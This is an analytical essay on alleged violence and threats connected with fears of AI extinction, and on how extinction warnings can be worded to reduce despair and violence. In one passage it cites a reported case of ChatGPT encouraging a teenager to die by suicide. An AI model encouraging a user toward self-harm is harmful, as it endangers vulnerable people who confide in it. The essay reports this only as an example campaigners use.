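In November 2025, callers told the San Francisco police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and kill people. OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place, and no attack followed. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that he had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during an argument in which he suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI had alerted OpenAI and the police after he disappeared. He was still missing in July 2026, so no court has tested these allegations.

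The Zizians are a small, loosely connected group that grew out of the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, where people have discussed the dangers of AI for decades. The authorities have linked people in or near the group to violence in which six people died: a landlord, the parents of an associate, a US Border Patrol agent and two associates of the group. In August 2025 federal prosecutors said they would seek the death penalty for the person accused of murdering the agent.

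The group is poor evidence of how extinction warnings affect the general public, though commentators sometimes cite it as proof that fear of AI leads to killing. Some members took the danger of AI very seriously, but they also took radical veganism and unusual theories about the mind seriously. None of the victims built AI, and the disputes that led up to the deaths were about rent, family and a traffic stop. The group may show how an isolated circle with extreme beliefs can come to accept violence.

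The most recent cases are threats that people allegedly typed into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a user in San Francisco who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* reports that Anthropic gave the FBI the messages and user data of a man in South Korea who had threatened the company's headquarters. Police visited him and found no dangerous materials.

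Neither man's motive is clear. Someone who threatens a company through its own product may fear extinction, be angry about a subscription, be ill or be joking. Anthropic learned of both cases because it could see the conversations, so the number of known threats depends partly on how closely the company monitors conversations, and a rise in that number would not show that hostility had grown.

### Whether one attack prompted another

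Three of these incidents happened within one week in April, so imitation may have played a part. But if the accused man had been planning for weeks, as prosecutors say, he cannot have got the idea from the Indianapolis shooting four days earlier.

The threat of November 2025 is a likelier model, because it involved the same company and the same city. Ray Surette's six signs of a copied crime give a way to check:

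| Sign | The April attack, compared with the November threat |
|---|---|
| Came after the publicised crime | Yes, by five months |
| Shares its theme | Yes, violence against OpenAI over advanced AI |
| Shares specific details | Only the target, OpenAI's offices |
| Offender saw the material repeatedly | No public evidence |
| Offender said he had copied it | The sworn statement mentions no model |
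| Someone else said so | Nobody with knowledge of his plans |

Only the first two signs are clearly present, and almost any later attack on the company would have shown them, because OpenAI is the best-known AI company and two people could choose it independently. The missing signs don't prove that the man wasn't imitating an earlier attacker. An agent who writes such a statement includes only enough facts to justify an arrest, and details of what the man read may come out later.

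The gunfire on 12 April has even less in common with the firebomb. It happened at the same address soon afterwards, when news coverage was at its height. Without a known motive, nobody can say whether the coverage had anything to do with it.

There is better evidence that the accused man wanted others to copy him. He allegedly signed the document, called on others to join him and emailed a version to people at his former college on the day of the attack. He seems to have wanted an audience for himself or for his cause. The U.S. Attorney's Office then published his name, pictures of the alleged attack and a line from his letter. Campaigners against giving mass shooters fame ask newsrooms to leave out such material, and prosecutors could have announced the charges without most of it.

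### Whether extinction warnings radicalise people

Within days of the April attack, people were arguing over who was to blame. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused critics of AI of inspiring political violence.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, made the fullest case in Goldman's article. She argues that when prominent people keep saying extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if a follower takes extreme action. She thinks young, anxious people looking for a purpose can be radicalised even if no speaker calls for violence. Her example is a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore, who leads Pause AI US, stresses how little time may be left, though Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore never advocates violence in it. Weiss-Blatt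 also regards the lockdown of November 2025 as an ignored warning.

Some of the evidence supports her. The accused man was young, and his alleged writings predicted human extinction. He spent time on the server of the campaign group Pause AI, where he posted in December 2025 that time was short and people should act. Extinction warnings probably played some part in how he understood the world and whom he chose as a target.

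But her claim is about cause, so a shared subject is not enough to support it without reason to think that he would not have become violent if he had never heard the warnings. He had apparently followed the subject for two years before the attack, and his lawyers say that he became psychotic shortly before it, which both count against a simple version of her claim. Blame is also hard to assign because Altman, the alleged victim, was among the company leaders who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so the man could have learned of the danger from him.

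Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote *Stop the Machines*, a book about anti-technology extremism, objects to treating campaigners and extremists as one movement. The networks he studies include violent anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists, who see technology as a single interdependent system and want to destroy it. Pause AI, by contrast, wants governments to halt one kind of research. Lubrano also thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups.

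That answers people who lump all critics of AI together, but it doesn't fully answer Weiss-Blatt, who worries about what prominent speakers say and how often. An organisation can forbid violence and still have members who draw violent conclusions from its claims. But no public information connects the accused man to any of the networks Lubrano studies, so expertise in those networks may not help much in predicting the next such case.

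### Grievances without extinction

Other explanations place the cause in AI and the way companies are introducing it. A terrorism researcher at the Royal Military College of Canada argues that AI creates a new kind of grievance because nobody seems responsible for the harm it does. For example, an automated system may replace a worker whom no manager singled out, or an algorithm may refuse a benefits claim because of design choices that strangers made months before. Research on political violence suggests that people act on discontent more readily when they have someone to blame. The researcher suggests that if AI makes it hard to see who is responsible, anger may shift to visible people, such as a famous executive or a local politician who approved a data centre.

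He bases this theory on historical parallels and has not tested it on a set of cases. It fits the Indianapolis case well, since a councillor is easier to find than the companies behind the demand for computing power. It fits the April attack less well, because people who warn of extinction often say who is responsible, and the accused man's alleged list of names suggests he had no trouble deciding whom to blame.

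According to the theory, violence also becomes more likely when people who have suffered harm believe they have no lawful way to stop it. Lawful ways were sometimes available that same month. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions a town of 12,000 near St. Louis where voters removed every council member up for re-election after the council had approved a data centre. The voters and the gunman in Indianapolis had the same complaint, so the complaint alone cannot explain the shooting.

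According to the argument about desperation that Combs reported, industry leaders may weaken people's faith in lawful action when they describe AI as inevitable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and his co-founder Jack Clark said three days after the attack that AI would change the world "in a vast way". Someone who believes such forecasts and expects no government to intervene could feel as trapped as someone who expects extinction.

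The April case only weakly supports this explanation. Goldman reports that the accused man had joined the online spaces of Pause AI and Stop AI, so he may once have had some faith in peaceful campaigning and then lost it, but joining a forum doesn't show that he ever had it. The surveys by Tausch and colleagues offer only mixed evidence that losing such faith leads to support for violence, and nothing public shows that he had been listening to optimistic forecasts from the industry. People who defend the warnings have as much difficulty proving their explanation as critics have proving theirs.

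### What activists and companies did

Both campaign groups condemned the April attack and said the suspect had never been a member. Pause AI said none of his 34 messages contained an explicit call to violence, and Elmore said the suspect had taken no official role. The suspect had been on one group's public server for two years. Whether that made him a member depends partly on the definition, but he was clearly at the edge of the organisation.

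The groups had rules before the attack. Pause AI forbids violence and vets its volunteers. It also rejects peaceful law-breaking, and Elmore says she expelled the founders of Stop AI because they wanted to use it. Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group says it removed both of its founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

According to Stop AI, the suspect joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. The rule kept violent talk off the forum, where it might have influenced others, but it probably did not change his mind, and the group then lost track of him. He had asked about the rules without making a threat, so there was little to report to the police. In the co-founder's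 case in November, the danger was explicit and the group reported it.

Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argues that the attack makes peaceful organising more important because organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Research on frightening messages makes this plausible, since people respond better when they see an action that might work. The April case weakens her argument, because the suspect had found two organisations that offered peaceful action. Campaigns may prevent some violence this way, but there is no record of the people they divert.

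The companies have tightened security and called for calmer language. After the first attack on his home, Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, asked for criticism in good faith and urged people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Anthropic has reported threats to the authorities. Brinsa counts two such reports in six weeks and notes that the company has not published its threshold for making them.

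*Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September that the company was also working on a way to monitor activism against AI. Reporting a death threat is easy to defend, but monitoring lawful protesters is riskier because it could persuade them that the companies regard all opposition as dangerous. Lubrano advises companies and governments to engage with such groups, and points to the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their objections to new machines. The Canadian researcher likewise expects that treating opposition to AI as a security problem would make violence more likely. Both rely on history, and no one has compared companies that monitor activists with companies that do not.

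### What the cases cannot show

News reports cover the people who allegedly attacked someone, but not those who heard the same warnings and did nothing. Polls give a rough idea of how many there are. In Jain's poll, 27% of registered American voters thought extinction by AI likely, which is roughly 46 million of about 170 million voters. If ten of them had attacked someone over AI in a year, that would be fewer than one in four million.

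Such a low rate doesn't make the warnings harmless, because their effect depends on how many attacks there would have been without them. If five of the 46 million would have committed a political attack this year anyway, a warning that led one of them to choose an AI executive instead of a politician would leave the total at five. A warning that moved a sixth person to violence would raise it to six. The news would report one attack on an AI executive in either case, but only in the second would the warning have added to the violence. The redirected attack would still matter to the executive and the people who work near him.

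Motives are also uncertain because people infer them afterwards, often with a stake in the answer. Prosecutors benefit from evidence of a deliberate ideological plan, and defence lawyers from evidence of illness. Campaign groups want to show that the suspect had no connection to them, while their critics want to show that he was a follower. Even a suspect's own written statement gives only the explanation he chose, and he may have adopted the cause because it made an existing anger seem noble.

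Journalists looked only for attacks linked to AI, and their list combines a dispute over a local building with fear of human extinction. Treating every incident on it as violence caused by extinction warnings would overstate the danger, as would leaving out the suspects' other troubles. A count limited to acts whose motive a court has established would understate it, because courts move slowly and some suspects are never found.

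A trial in the April case could produce the kind of dated messages and searches that Mohiyeddini asks for as proof of influence. That evidence would concern only one man and could not show how the same words affected the millions of others who read them.

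## How an extinction warning can be worded

No study has measured whether one wording of an extinction warning causes more despair or violence than another. The table grades the evidence on nine features of a warning. "Direct" evidence would come from studies of AI warnings that measured a harmful response. "Borrowed" evidence comes from research on another subject, and "plausible" means that the advice rests on untested reasoning alone.

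| Feature | Harm it bears on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability and uncertainty | Despair | Plausible |
| Certainty of doom | Despair, perhaps violence | Borrowed from health and climate messages; plausible for violence |
| A near date | Despair, perhaps violence | Borrowed from forecasts about AI and jobs; plausible for violence |
| Images of death | Despair | Plausible |
| A concrete action open to the reader | Despair, perhaps violence | Borrowed from health messages; plausible for violence |
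| Named individuals as culprits | Violence | Borrowed from surveys of groups in conflict |
| Violent metaphor | Violence | Borrowed from experiments with political advertisements |
| The claim that lawful means have failed | Violence and despair | Borrowed from surveys; plausible for despair |
| Sources of support | Despair, sometimes violence | Borrowed from suicide prevention; plausible for violence |

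None of the nine has direct evidence.

### Describing the danger

A stated probability lets readers see how large the writer thinks the danger is and how much chance remains of a good outcome, whereas "a real risk" leaves them to guess. But a number can mislead when it is quoted without its conditions. The 70% that Kestin and Soares recorded at Harvard was conditional on nobody outside the companies intervening, and it covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Such an estimate needs the words "if governments do nothing", which also show readers what could lower it.

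A warning that doom is certain implies that nothing readers do will matter, a belief close to Beck's definition of hopelessness. Such a warning may lead readers to withdraw, since research on climate messages suggests that anger or distress can move people to act when they believe action would work, but can make them withdraw when they think it futile (*AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse in climate-change campaigns on X*, 2026).

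The link between certain doom and violence is weaker. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026), who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that people who see an apocalypse coming tolerate more risk and may come to support extreme acts. Abrams cites the Islamic State and far-right groups that want to hasten the collapse of society as examples. Those groups also praised killing and gave recruits a part in it, so they can't show what apocalyptic belief does by itself. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans, roughly 100 million adults, thought they were living in the end times, and almost all of those people are peaceful.

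Putting a near date in a warning seems to make people a little more worried but not much more persuaded. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults. Participants read forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at various dates between 2026 and 2060. Those who read the earlier dates were slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, but their support for retraining or a basic income hardly changed. The experiment was about jobs, and people may react differently to a date for their own death.

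PauseAI's *Core messaging and talking points*, a handbook for its spokespeople, tells them to say that we may have less than a decade and that the window for action is closing. If they believe that, leaving out the timeframe would hide part of the warning. They can still say whose forecast it is and that it is uncertain. But a deadline might persuade an angry reader that there is no time for slow, lawful methods. No study has tested this.

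An extinction warning claims that everyone could die, and describing those deaths vividly adds fear without adding information. Abrams quotes the trailer for a documentary about AI, in which a speaker mentions knowing people working on AI risk who "don't expect their children to make it to high school". The line presents the death of children as near and almost certain, but gives listeners no reason to believe it. Health messages that mentioned death tended to persuade least, but it is not known whether vivid images of death cause lasting despair.

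The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone if it arrives soon. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he writes that he would not hide this from his children, but he also wouldn't dwell on it by telling them that they may not get to grow up, because that would distress them to no purpose.

### Describing people and remedies

Suggesting a concrete action probably helps only if readers believe it would work. In the health experiments, that belief seemed to matter more than whether the action was easy. So "write to your representative" is weaker advice without an explanation of which law the letter would support and how that law would reduce the danger.

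The action should also be one that a person can finish. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* tells readers that there are no adults in the room and that they must each take responsibility. Some people will find this energising, but a conscientious reader with a job and a family may conclude that they are failing humanity, much as a person in crisis may feel unable to match a heroic recovery story.

How a warning assigns blame matters mainly for the risk of violence. In surveys, contempt for an opponent is associated with support for violence, while anger is mostly associated with lawful protest. When PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US, it adopted a rule of criticising what people at AI companies did and not their character, and wrote, "We do not make humans the problem." Commenters on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* objected that the public needs to judge whether executives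 can be trusted. One thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence.

As a compromise, another commenter suggested that organisations report what anyone can check, such as a promise that a company made and later dropped, and leave judgements of character to individuals. This seems the best available rule, because it keeps executives accountable and gives readers a reason for anger that doesn't depend on despising anyone. A warning should never include a home address, because no one needs one to hold an executive to account.

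The same commenters disagreed about a harder case, a call for "Nuremberg trials" of AI company staff. Some took it as a call for violence, because those trials led to executions for crimes that the law defined only afterwards. Others thought a criminal trial was the opposite of violence. Whoever is right, "prosecute companies that break safety laws" expresses the lawful part of the demand without suggesting executions.

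Avoiding violent metaphors has the strongest evidence of the nine, because randomised experiments support it. The political science site Good Authority notes that the texts in Kalmoe's experiment were nonpartisan, so the metaphors raised support for violence without attacking either party. Such words are easy to use without noticing, and even the Center for AI Safety's advice on talking about AI mentions "the values we're fighting for". "Race" is a less clear case, since it describes competition rather than combat.

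The claim that lawful means have failed could cause both despair and violence. In a 1998 Pew survey and the surveys that Good Authority describes, people who distrusted the government were more likely to support violence against it, though the distrust may not have caused the support. After the April attacks, the campaign group PauseAI wrote in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* that some fearful people had lost faith in the democratic process and that this could, at worst, end in violence.

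A writer can report a defeat without predicting that every later attempt will fail. California's bill SB 1047 would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, but the governor vetoed it. Reporting the veto leaves open the possibility of another bill, while writing "Politicians will never act" makes a forecast that nobody can support.

Some people tell campaigners that anyone who really expected extinction would be attacking AI companies. *You can't trust violence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a campaigner who had warned the companies about a possible attacker, rejects this for practical reasons, arguing that attacks would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent and make international cooperation harder. A reader who thinks the stakes override ordinary morality may find these reasons more persuasive than a plain condemnation, so they are worth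 including when a writer has to address violence.

A warning can include sources of support in one sentence. The evidence for doing so comes from suicide prevention, where attention to a song about a crisis line brought more calls. Besides using 988, people in the United States can text HOME to 741741, a crisis line listed by Mental Health America. The Jed Foundation's *How to Cope When You're Feeling Hopeless About the World* recommends community, regular rest and the example of others. For people drawn towards violence, Life After Hate offers confidential conversations with former extremists, social workers and mental health providers.

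Offering a helpline could also do some harm if the wording suggests that belief in the danger is an illness, or that suicide is a usual reaction to it. The offer should therefore mention sleeplessness or hopelessness rather than fear of AI itself. Scammell and DivineMango add that what helps one person may be bad for another.

### Which suicide-reporting rules apply

WHO wrote its 14 recommendations for reports of a death, and only some of them make sense for a warning.

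Six of WHO's recommendations for reporting on suicide also suit a warning about extinction. Writers can give accurate facts, name a few sources of help, use sober headlines, avoid language that makes death attractive, include stories of coping, and look after colleagues who work on a distressing subject. WHO would usually leave the word "suicide" out of a headline, but a headline warning about extinction has to say "extinction" or something equally clear. The rule on language would exclude Yudkowsky's "die with dignity", which makes death sound like an achievement.

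Stories of coping need the most adaptation. For AI, they would describe someone who takes the danger seriously and still lives well. Mowshowitz comes close when he argues that normal life is worth living even for people who think doom is likely, and advises them to save for retirement and have children if they want them. He points out that people have long lived under the threat of nuclear war. No trial has tested whether such accounts help.

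Seven rules apply only to reports of a suicide or an attack. They cover the method, the place, pictures and recordings, the contents of notes, celebrity deaths, single-cause explanations and interviews with the bereaved. For an attack, the rule on notes becomes a rule against publishing manifestos, and the rule on celebrity deaths becomes one against making the attacker famous.

Moral praise of an attacker is another danger. A study reported in PsyPost (Dolan, 2026) suggests that after the killing of an American health insurance executive, the arrest of a suspect whom some people treated as a folk hero increased Democrats' support for violence against Republicans. A campaigner who calls an attack on an AI executive wrong "but understandable" may encourage a similar reaction.

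These seven rules apply again whenever a warning mentions a death. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* suggests pointing to real incidents, and one of its examples is that ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to die by suicide. Campaigners who use that example are reporting a suicide, and may attribute it to a single cause if they are not careful. A case of fraud using fake video, another of the Center's examples, shows present harm without that risk.

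The rule against prominence and repetition is meant to keep accounts of an act away from people who might copy it, so it does not suit a warning that has to reach the public. A milder version may suit private conversation. Mowshowitz, for example, would answer a dying relative's question honestly but would not raise the subject unasked.

### Advice that campaigners already give

The Center for AI Safety advises people to start from shared values, avoid jargon, admit uncertainty and listen before speaking. It warns against hyperbole and "scaremongering for the sake of it", because listeners who hear no source of hope will end up hopeless. It suggests mentioning that governments have begun to test AI models and that listeners can write to their representatives.

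The campaign group ControlAI gives similar advice in *Talking to friends and the public*. It recommends starting with what AI can already do, then discussing near-term problems and only then extinction, an order that Engagious later recommended too. It also advises speakers to end with concrete next steps and to mention successful preparations for other dangers, such as the Dutch flood defences and the 2022 mission in which NASA deflected an asteroid. The health research favours messages that suggest protective action works, as these examples do.

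Neither guide cites a study, and parts of their advice look doubtful given the evidence. ControlAI suggests quoting company leaders, but the executives' warnings left conservatives unconvinced in the dial tests. One of ControlAI's sample speeches says that if we start preparing only when we are about to lose control of AI, it will be too late. This is a fair argument for acting early, but a listener who thinks we are already about to lose control will hear only that it is too late.

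PauseAI says it avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, not because they fail. A study showing that insults attract supporters would therefore not undermine its reason for the rule.

On AI risk forums, some users have asked others to make pessimistic posts actionable and to consider the emotions they arouse. Others think this could go too far. One replied that outrage at the companies is more useful than despair, even though it could motivate violence, and that a community that forbids anger may have little left but depression. Another wanted accuracy to come first wherever it conflicts with readers' feelings. These users identify the right trade-offs, but they rely on their own experience and general ideas about human nature.

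### One warning written two ways

The statements of September 2026 supply the facts for an example. Here is a version that contains most of the risky features:

> Time is running out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. His company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The monsters who run the AI companies are at war to build it first, and Anthropic's chief executive offers only a call to pace the work and let in more outside observers. Politicians will never stop them. Imagine your children's last day.

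A second version keeps the probability, the period and the facts:

> Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He is talking about future systems, and other experts give higher and lower figures. His company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which it and its rivals are competing to build. Anthropic's chief executive has called for companies and countries to coordinate the pace of the work and let in more outside observers. A law requiring observers might not be enough, but it could let outsiders raise the alarm sooner. You can ask your representative whether they would vote for such a law. If worry about AI is keeping you awake or making life feel pointless, you can talk to someone you trust, or call or text 988 in the United States.

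The opening line is cut because "within ten years" already gives the timing, and "running out" makes an estimate sound like a countdown. The sentence about other experts makes clear that the figure is a judgement. "Monsters" encourages contempt, and "at war" is a violent metaphor that "competing" can replace without losing the meaning.

The first version mentions the proposal for observers only to mock it. The second presents it as an example of what could be done, and includes an acknowledgement that it might fail and a small task for the reader. In the health experiments, admitting that a remedy could fail did not seem to weaken a message. The second version also leaves out the sentence about children, which added only an image. The line about support comes last and is meant for readers who have symptoms, not for everyone who believes the warning.

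"Politicians will never stop them" can also be cut. It is a prediction without evidence, so cutting it removes no information about the danger. A writer who has evidence that legislators are unwilling to act should give that evidence.

The second version is more than 50% longer, which matters on social media. If only two sentences fit, the first sentence and the request to the representative should stay, with "one" in the request replaced by "a law requiring outside observers".

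Researchers could test the two warnings with the method used in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of texts and answered again. The packets described AI systems either in human terms or without them, and one extra packet stressed severe risks to society. A test of the two warnings would need added questions about hopelessness, approval of violence and the size of the danger.

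### Whether softer wording misleads people

The main objection to softening a warning is that people have a right to know about a danger to their lives, and a writer shouldn't decide for them how much they can bear. The number of lives at stake strengthens this objection. A 10% chance of extinction amounts to more than 800 million expected deaths among people alive today, so if blunt warnings reduced that chance even slightly, the benefit might outweigh the harm they do.

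Soares argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that many people who understand the danger are too timid to state it, and that listeners notice. He thinks politicians took SB 1047 for ordinary regulation of a new industry because it proposed annual reports, a mild measure if its supporters really believed that everyone might die. A friend who helped draft the bill thinks instead that a milder one might have passed, and Soares concedes that the veto is consistent with both views.

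His other evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which does not soften its message. The publishers or authors approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. This suggests that some influential readers will accept a blunt warning, but people who agreed to endorse the book were not typical readers, and none of this evidence concerns despair or violence. The Harvard event is somewhat better evidence that blunt talk can change minds, especially among people new to the subject.

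The strongest reply is that a writer can change what surrounds a claim without changing the claim. Soares largely agrees. He says that by cowardice he means timid content, not a mild tone, and he accepts that sounding arrogant can cause a backlash. Both versions of the example give the same estimate of the danger, but the second leaves out the alarming language, the insults and an unsupported prediction about politicians.

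Even with this distinction, the text around a claim can change what readers believe. In Roniger's experiment, the hopeful article raised readers' perception of the risk less than the fearful one did. If readers of a gentler warning come away thinking the chance is 1% when the writer said 10%, the writer has misled them, even if each sentence was accurate. A harsher warning is also misleading if its readers come away thinking that extinction is certain. A writer can check for both problems by asking a few readers what probability the text gave and what the writer thinks might reduce it.

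Harsh wording may also achieve something that gentle wording does not. Roniger's fearful article won the most support for a six-month pause, though that result is tentative. In the health experiments, the most frightening messages worked no better than moderate ones. The high stakes could justify a warning's harmful features only if those features led people to do more, and there is little sign that insults and violent metaphors have that effect.

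Candour is hardest for someone who believes that extinction is nearly certain. They can't honestly give "above 10%" as their own view, but they can give their own figure, explain it and say that many experts disagree. They can also make clear that their prediction is conditional. The title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves open the possibility that nobody will build superintelligence.

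There is also reason to be suspicious when AI companies ask for calm, because they gain when the public worries less and so have an interest in treating any frightening statement as dangerous. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* notes that Altman asked critics to "de-escalate the rhetoric" after the attack on his home, although in 2015 he had called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Advice about wording is easier to trust if it doesn't ask speakers to change the risk they state, and if it applies equally to executives who tell the public that nobody can stop AI.
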